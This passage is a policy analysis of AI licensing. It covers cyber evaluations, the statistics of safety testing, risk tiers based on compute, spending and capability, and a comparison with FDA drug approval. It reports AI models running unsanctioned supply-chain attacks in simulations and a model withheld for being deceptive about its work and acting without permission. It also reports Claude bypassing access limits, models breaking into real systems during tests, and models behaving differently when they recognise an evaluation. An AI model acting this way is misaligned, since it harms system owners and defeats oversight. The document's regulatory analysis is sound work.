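Besides applying known techniques, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute had not seen models do this in its simulated networks before.

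A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

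The network also had no security team watching it, no cloud systems and no real users. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test did not measure what an ordinary customer could do. But the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that succeeds every time may be capable of much more.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator that looked only at Sol's score of zero would have had no sign that the next model would succeed every time. Shorter tests showed a large but less abrupt improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware in which the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

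Long tests tend to produce sudden jumps in completion rates because a model has to get every step right. The Last Ones, an earlier network from the institute, has 32 steps. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would finish 3% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 99% of the time would finish 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, which reduces the effect. A regulator would still get earlier warning if it recorded how far each model got as well as whether it finished.

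### The rule of three

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, a rule of thumb that statisticians call the rule of three.

To derive it, let *p* be the chance that a single trial fails. The chance that all *n* trials pass is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*.

The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

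*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05*, which is about −3. When *p* is small, *ln(1 − p)* is very close to −*p*, so *p ≈ 3/n*.

Suppose Larkspur wants to show that Heron gives a dangerous answer less than once in a million requests. It needs three million trials without a dangerous answer, or about 4.7 million if one trial produces a dangerous answer. Even at a rate of one in a million, Heron would give a thousand dangerous answers a day if it served a billion requests daily.

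| Trials, all clean | Failure rate is below about | Failures a day this allows, at a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 56,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The test size in the second row is close to that of a real test. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Even if a model passed every task in a test that size, it could still fail tens of thousands of times a day in a product with a billion daily requests.

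Larkspur could afford to run three million short questions, which would cost $30,000 at a cent each, but not three million runs of a long test like Zero Energy, which would cost about $500 million at $168 each. Confirming aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours this way would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, so aircraft makers cannot rely on testing alone.

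### Why independence flatters the tester

The rule assumes that each trial provides new information. But testers often write a limited number of scenarios and vary the wording, and a model that passes one version of a scenario will probably pass the others.

Suppose Larkspur's three million trials consist of 3,000 scenarios with 1,000 variants each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of only 0.1. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (1,000 − 1) × 0.1, or about 101. Larkspur has the equivalent of roughly 30,000 independent trials, so it can claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, which would allow 100,000 failures a day.

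Requests after release are not a random sample, because attackers look for the ones that work and share them. A trick that a tester would count as one failure may then cause thousands. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, a big improvement on 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have a 95% chance of success within 34 attempts, so OpenAI's monitoring would have to catch the attacker before then.

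### Drawing out what a model can do

Testers can miss an ability because they do not draw it out, which researchers call weak elicitation. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have beaten Zero Energy with more time, different prompting or a larger allowance of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's abilities depend on its context, prompts and connected tools.

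Running a test only a few times makes this worse. If a model fails twelve times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. At that rate, an attacker who tried twelve times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers have a fixed budget and a few days, while a popular model has millions of users, some of whom will spend months looking for better methods.

In August 2026, after testing GPT-6 Astra internally, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, the top level in its own safety policy. As a precaution, it expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By the launch in September, OpenAI had decided that the model did reach that level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era,"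 OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

A licensing law could use the same default and treat a model as dangerous until skilled testers have tried hard to draw out a dangerous ability and failed. The developer, who can do most to improve the testing, would then bear the consequences if it was weak. The law would also treat some harmless models as dangerous, particularly those from small companies that cannot pay for thorough tests.

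### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. For the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

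There is some evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report it published with the model, describes test conversations in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A good score may therefore partly reflect the model's recognition of the test, and adding more trials of the same kind would not correct the error.

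A model that recognises a test could also look worse than it is, if it behaves recklessly because it believes everything is simulated. This possibility complicates the results of a test that the AI Security Institute ran on GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute told the model to complete a hacking evaluation and watched whether it attacked anything outside the task. Another AI simulated the surroundings, so no real system was at risk. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The overall rate was 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026).

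That figure may not predict how often the model would attack real targets, but the danger is real. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the institute documented during earlier cyber tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

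OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's tests included a large set of coding tasks, while the institute turned off the classifiers meant to block such attacks and chose a situation in which models had already gone wrong. But a regulator that received only OpenAI's results would have been falsely reassured. Regulators should choose some of the test scenarios themselves and keep them secret from the developer.

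### New versions, new tools and short deadlines

A test result applies to the version tested. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance, but the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

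The same model can do different things with different tools. The institute kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy test, but a customer may connect a model to the web, a company's email or another AI system. Safeguards can also change after a test. After the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards for the public and a more permissive version for approved security professionals. A licence would have to specify which of these versions it covered.

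Testers often have very little time before release. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the system card on 17 November. The median run took 15.4 hours, so only about six typical runs would fit into four days one after another. The institute could fit in twelve only by running several at once. In 2025 METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before release. Both periods are much shorter than the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

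A regulator can prepare some tests in advance, but they may not stay useful for long. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. The test can no longer show whether the next model is better at breaking in, except by comparing speed and cost. A licensing authority would therefore need to keep building harder tests before it knew which models would need them, and to get early versions of models in time to investigate surprising results.

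### The model that OpenAI held back

Tests can still lead a company to cancel a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its immediate predecessor in two respects, as Zeff (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*:

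- It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done.
- It was more likely to exceed its authority by pressing ahead without permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release safely.

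To reach this decision, OpenAI only had to notice that the new model was worse than the old one, which takes far fewer trials than estimating a tiny failure rate. If the share of tasks with a dishonest report rose from 2% to 4%, about 1,100 independent tasks for each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Regulators could use such comparisons to catch deterioration with relatively few trials. But under a rule that each model must be no worse than the last, a dangerous model would pass whenever its predecessor was equally dangerous.

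The decision also suggests that a company's own tests can be useful despite commercial pressure, since OpenAI gave up a more capable product shortly before its launch. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard for passing and decided what to do about the result, and a competitor with the same results could have released its model. A licence would make the outcome depend less on the company's judgement, provided the regulator saw the same results and had a standard to compare them with.

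### What formal proof covers

Mathematical proof avoids the statistical problem. In formal verification, someone states a property of a program precisely and proves that it holds for every permitted input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, which other software reuses. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

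The proofs cover 239 small, existing test programs for these libraries. Developers normally use such programs for fuzzing, which means feeding software huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Like any other test, fuzzing can't rule out a failure on an input it hasn't tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs establish that each program will exit normally on every input below 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

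This guarantee is very strong but limited. A library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer. The proofs also rely on mathematical models of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a type much less common than the x86 chips in most servers. Other researchers are making progress on x86. Zellic, a security company, believes it has published the first proof to cover a complete x86 program of a common type running on Linux, as Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

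A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, so the program can still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a collection of 161 programming problems with formal specifications. They found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, all of which the collection's creators had accepted.

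Nobody knows how to write the specification for an AI model's conduct. Larkspur could state mathematically that a program must never read outside its own memory, but it has no such definition of "gives no material help towards a biological weapon". Whether an answer gives material help depends on what the user already knows, what else they have asked and what they intend to do. Proving that Larkspur's software runs Heron's calculations correctly would not solve the problem, because a correct calculation can produce a dangerous answer.

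Proofs that software is free of particular flaws could still reduce the harm a dangerous model does, because attackers could not exploit those flaws. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues that insecure software is the deeper problem and that governments should fix it instead of making developers wait for permission. But most software has no such proofs yet, and the Astra models took over a network that followed many standard defensive practices. More secure software also would not protect people from biological weapons.

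Developers could use the same methods on the systems around a model. Larkspur might prove that every request to Heron passes through its safety filter and that no user can switch the filter off. A regulator could then accept that part of the safety case without millions of trials. The regulator would still need tests to find out how often the filter misses dangerous requests.

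## Which systems would need a licence, and how would risk tiers be set?

Nobody could run an eight-week laboratory trial on every AI system, and most systems do not need one. A licensing law therefore has to sort systems into risk tiers, which are legal classes that each carry their own duties. Legislators could sort them by the computing used in training, the developer's size, the intended use, the model's position relative to its rivals or its demonstrated abilities, but the criteria that are easiest to measure are the least useful for judging danger.

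### Counting operations

A compute threshold is a tier boundary set by the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training. The EU puts it at 10²⁵ operations, while the American state laws and the June House draft put it at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate their total before they start, using a standard approximation:

*compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*.

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. For each token of text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

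*6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵*.

This is well above the European threshold but only about a third of the American one. The start-up would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Meta used a similar amount, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, to train Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model of almost the same size.

Nobody has an exact count of the models above each line, because developers rarely publish their compute totals. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above the European line and another 22 that might be. Epoch AI describes only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and inferred many of the others from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The true number must be higher by now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts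 between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above the American line by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

Some of these models are odd candidates for a licence. Epoch AI's list includes one from the Saudi oil company Aramco, as well as the video generators Sora and Veo, which have little to do with hacking or biological weapons. Fixed thresholds also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continues, a threshold set at today's frontier would be a fifth of the frontier level in one year and a twenty-fifth in two.

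Using more computing power does not guarantee a more capable model either. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

### More ability without more training

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the start-up's model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its total would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds.

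Distillation can lower the total further. Suppose the start-up uses its original model to write 10 trillion tokens of worked solutions, then trains a new 30-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the solutions takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations, because producing a token needs about two operations per parameter. Training the small model takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The EU counts computing spent on artificial training data, but the total of 9.8 × 10²⁴ is still just below its threshold. The small model could gain much of the large one's skill in the subjects the solutions cover.

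Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, takes even less computation. Fine-tuning the original model on 10 billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of its original training. California adds a developer's own fine-tuning to the model's total, but such a small addition makes little difference. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200. Someone other than the developer could therefore make an open-weight model dangerous a week after it passed its tests.

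Models can also become more capable after training, because they often do better when they reason for longer. The start-up's original model uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for a million tokens first, it uses about a thousand times as many operations, none of which count towards the training total. A user can also run hundreds of small models on different parts of a problem.

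A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Californian bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Epoch AI thinks it was probably below the European threshold too.

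Even how to count operations is open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether operations should count twice if a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and what "training" means for a model that keeps learning after release. Regulators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and a company just above a threshold would have a reason to prefer an answer that put it below.

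A compute threshold is still useful as a first filter, because it gives a regulator early notice and does not depend on anyone's skill at testing. Toh and Jain recommend using it to raise a model's tier but never to lower it. A regulator could then examine a model because of its large compute total alone, without treating a small total as proof that a model is harmless.

### Regulating the company

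Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the June House draft exempted those below $50 million altogether, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. But revenue comes only after a product succeeds, so a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no customers could train a frontier model and remain exempt.

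Spending is a better measure, because a company has to spend money before it can build anything dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This would cover roughly five to ten firms in the United States. The list of firms would change more slowly than a list of leading models, and an official without technical training could keep it up to date.

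They mainly argue that many dangers do not come from a single model. A company might let a foreign government steal the method behind its next model, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. It might also combine two models that are safe separately but dangerous together. In one of their examples, a capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology is combined with a much weaker model that has it. A rule that only required examining each model alone would miss this danger.

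They compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A developer could report regularly on any major new ability it had found in any of its systems, and report big decisions between those regular reports.

A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its research among five subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Existing law already has ways to deal with this. Banking regulators, for instance, look at who controls a group of companies. Evasion would also be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers.

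The more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities get cheaper to build. If a company that spends $100 million can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold won't cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. A company-based rule also doesn't settle whether a particular model should be released. A regulator might be satisfied with Larkspur's security and management and still not know whether Heron's filters work.

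Their case is therefore strongest for deciding which developers to regulate. The regulator can then ask those developers about their models as well as their management.

### Intended use

The EU's high-risk list classifies AI systems by purpose, such as screening job applicants. Medical device regulators also start from intended use. This approach works well when the harm depends on the setting, since a mistake in a hiring tool matters more than the same mistake in a game. It mostly covers companies that sell or use AI for decisions about people. These companies already have to describe their product's purpose, so the tier is usually easy to determine.

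Risk tiers can still cover a very wide range of activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans or other services. The bill defined decisions so broadly that a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees it. The burden would have fallen on thousands of ordinary businesses, many of which know little about how the models work.

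A regulator can learn little about a general-purpose model such as Heron from its intended use, because attackers could use it to break into networks whatever purpose Larkspur declared. Toh and Jain therefore let a declared purpose raise a system's tier but never lower it below the tier its abilities require.

### Position at the frontier

A law could instead cover whichever models are the most advanced at the time. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those that were in the top five by training compute when they were released. Besides using a compute threshold, the EU treats a model as posing systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Steptoe.

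Such a threshold moves automatically, so legislators don't have to keep raising it, and a regulator's limited staff can focus on the models that nobody has seen before. But a developer may not know its rank until its rivals announce their own models, and the sixth most capable model might be almost identical to the fifth.

A relative line also lets dangerous models drop out of the top tier as the frontier advances. If a smaller company matches GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in 2028, its model may be far behind the frontier and need no licence, although it could do the same damage. Defences may have improved by then, but a regulator should check that before relaxing the rules. Being at the frontier is still a good reason to study a model closely.

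### Demonstrated ability

A capability threshold addresses danger most directly because it sets the tier by what a model can do. The leading companies already use such thresholds in their own policies. In OpenAI's 2025 policy, the "Critical" level for hacking covered models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The policy required safeguards for these models during development as well as at release. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra this rating and still released it, with safeguards. The public therefore learns little from a tier's name unless the law also specifies what a developer in that tier must do.

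Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new ones. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

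A law could likewise set a separate tier for each danger. If Heron were in the top tier for hacking and the bottom tier for biology, Larkspur would have to prove that its hacking filters worked but would not need a new laboratory trial. Toh and Jain prefer a single tier, set by a system's highest score on any measure. A single tier is simpler, but it could require precautions against dangers that a system doesn't pose.

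Their measures include autonomy, which ranges from answering single questions to acquiring resources and creating other agents. The European Commission similarly says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as a systemic risk. A capability rule therefore has to state which tools the model had during testing.

A regulator also cannot know that Heron needs the full set of biology tests until someone has tested it on biology. The usual solution is to screen many models briefly and examine fewer of them thoroughly. Suppose 60 models a year exceed a low compute or spending threshold, and five of them are dangerous.

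| Short screening test | Models sent for full tests each year | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones | About 16 | One every two years |
| Flags 99% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones | About 32 | One every 20 years |

The stricter screen doubles the work but misses a tenth as many dangerous models. If one miss could cause a catastrophe, the extra work is probably worth it.

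Companies may also avoid finding out what their models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to investigate or disclose it. Larkspur could run few biology tests on Heron and truthfully report that it had found nothing dangerous. Aircraft makers can be similarly tempted to classify a system as less hazardous than it is, as Boeing did with flight software on the 737 MAX.

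Treating untested models as dangerous would reverse this incentive. Toh and Jain suggest provisionally placing a system one tier higher until the developer supplies the evidence. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Under such a rule, Larkspur would want to test Heron to reduce its duties. But it would still gain from a low score, so someone else should run the tests that decide the tier.

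### How the criteria would sort four systems

Larkspur spends $4 billion a year on AI research. The table compares Heron with three other imaginary systems.

| System | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Developer spends over $1 billion | High-risk use | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The start-up's 400-billion-parameter model | Yes | No | No | No | Unknown |
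| A small distilled model that is excellent at hacking | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A hiring tool built on an old, small model | No | No | No | Yes | No |

A regulator can use compute and spending to decide which developers it deals with, and demonstrated ability to decide what each model's licence requires. The hiring tool can remain under separate rules for its use. This approach works for Heron and would at least get the start-up's model tested.

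The small hacking model is the hardest case, because nothing about its training or its developer would attract a regulator's attention. The regulator could test a sample of popular open-weight models, but might find the dangerous one only after thousands of people had downloaded it. Licensing the large model that the small one was distilled from would help only if the large model's developer could detect and stop the copying.

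### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out one of the most explicit schemes for licensing in tiers. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence:

- A **training licence** for anyone training a model above 10²⁵ operations. Applicants would submit plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut down a system that became too dangerous.
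- A **compute licence** for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An **application licence** for developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless they significantly increased its capabilities.

Larkspur and the data centre it used would therefore each need permission before training Heron. A bank that added Heron to its website would get automatic approval, but a company that turned Heron into an autonomous hacking agent would not.

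The compute licence would cover even fairly small data centres. ControlAI's limit of 10¹⁷ operations a second is the rated speed of about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, while Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of 700,000. A data centre at the limit would need more than three years of uninterrupted work to train a model using 10²⁵ operations. The low limit would make it harder to assemble a large training run from many small sites, but it would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold for computing clusters a thousand times higher.

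ControlAI also proposes bans that would apply to models of any size. Developers could not build systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments or improve other AI systems. Nor could they develop or deploy a system without a safety case. A regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and seek criminal penalties. These bans would cover the small models that a compute threshold misses, but they are much harder to define than the threshold. Leading laboratories routinely use models to write code for successor models, so a literal ban on AI improving AI would stop this work.

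The scheme's main advantage is that the regulator would get involved before training, so Larkspur could not avoid a licence by keeping Heron inside the company, as it could under many other proposals.

### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

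Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, possibly selling products based on the models' work in science, mathematics and business. Under a law that licensed only release, the company might never have to show a regulator the models. A strict release licence could encourage this, because the company would avoid the licensing delay and still profit.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company's own experience supports this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude:

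- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It also cut off live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

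More serious cases had come earlier. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Also in July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about this from a company blog post.

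Several of these incidents happened during the kind of evaluation that a licensing law would require, so a law that demanded more testing without setting rules for the tests could cause harm. Developers should have to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, have someone check that the isolation works, and report any escape.

European law covers this stage only partly. The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The definition reproduced in *AI Act Documents* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Developers must notify the Commission of very large models during training, but this is a much weaker requirement than having to get permission.

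A regulator could require a licence for internal use only when that use becomes risky. Requiring one for every internal use would be impractical, because researchers run unfinished versions of a model throughout training. Twenty Larkspur employees could test Heron on an isolated network without a licence. Larkspur would need one before giving Heron access to the internet, letting it change the company's software without close supervision, or offering it to 3,000 engineers. Larkspur would need another licence to release Heron to the public.

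These triggers depend on records that only Larkspur has. The regulator would need a right to inspect those records, and employees would need protection if they reported a breach. Enforcement would be harder than for a public launch, which everyone can see. But the regulator could examine Heron before Larkspur relied on it, and could later use some of the same evidence to decide on its release.

### Revising the tiers

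Any list of tiers will need frequent changes. The June House draft would have had the head of CAISI recommend updates to its key definitions once a year, starting by January 2028. If the compute used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, a compute threshold would fall behind by a factor of five between annual reviews. With reviews every three months, it would fall behind by a factor of only about 1.5.

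Frequent changes also create a risk of favouritism. Khan points out that an "adaptive" institution also has discretion, and that the company with the most technical expertise will have constant opportunities to influence it. She recommends the usual American rulemaking process, in which an agency publishes a proposed change, invites comments and gives reasons for its decision. This makes favouritism easier to spot and lets companies plan, but it often takes a year or more.

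The EU has a quicker procedure for individual models. The Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria listed in the Act. It must publish a list of designated models. After six months, a developer with new, detailed and objective reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Six months is a long wait when a model may be out of date within a year, so a licensing law should allow earlier appeals.

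Congress could combine the two approaches. The statute would name the dangers and state what each tier requires, while the regulator would maintain the tests and pass marks through public consultation. In an emergency, the regulator could move models up a tier immediately, but the change would lapse after 90 days unless the regulator published its evidence and confirmed the change. Moving models down would always require consultation, because a mistake in that direction could be impossible to reverse.

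Suppose researchers discover in April 2027 that a cheap fine-tuning method makes models much better at hacking. The regulator could set a temporary pass mark on a named test for every model vulnerable to the method, regardless of who built it. The export order of June 2026, by contrast, covered only Anthropic's models. Larkspur could challenge the test or submit better evidence.

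## What does the approval of medicines and medical devices show?

Supporters of AI licensing often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines and many medical devices in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see its drug approval process as a template for controlling AI development in stages, because companies deal with the regulator long before they have a product to sell. The process shows that a government can make a large industry prove that its products are safe before selling them. But drug trials rely on conditions that general-purpose AI models mostly do not meet.

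### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA the animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for each study. The agency has 30 days to review them. It can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops a trial, if volunteers would face unreasonable risks or the investigators are unqualified. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, says such holds are rare and describes the three phases of trials that normally follow:

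| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for early signs of benefit and more side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show a benefit and find less common side effects | 25–30% |

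Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that only six or seven in every 100 drugs get through all three phases. The company then applies for approval, and the FDA's doctors, statisticians and chemists examine the data. This usually takes 10 to 12 months, so human trials and review together take roughly three to eight years. The application fee is $4.6 million for fiscal year 2027, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. That is small compared with the total cost of developing a drug, which most estimates put between $1 billion and $3 billion when they include failed drugs.

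Monitoring continues after approval because even a large trial misses rare harms. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, it probably affects fewer than one person in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, it could still harm up to 1,000 of them.

The approval system is fairly predictable. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that the agency approved 46 novel drugs in 2025 and met its target date for 44 of them. It approved 39 at the first attempt and the other seven after at least one more round of review, so a refusal often only delays a product.

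This predictability costs a lot of money. Drug companies' fees will provide the FDA with a base of about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2027, a hundred times the budget that Sexton reports for CAISI. Even so, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before. The FDA has also struggled to speed up its reviews. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency has quietly shelved a pilot programme that aimed to cut some reviews to one or two months.

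If Heron entered a process this long in 2027, Larkspur would get a decision between 2030 and 2035. The largest training runs in 2030 would use 125 times as much computing as those in 2027, if the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI found continued. Mark and Scher also warn that normal administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

### Why drug trials work

Drug trials are informative because of four conditions, and Heron meets them only in part.

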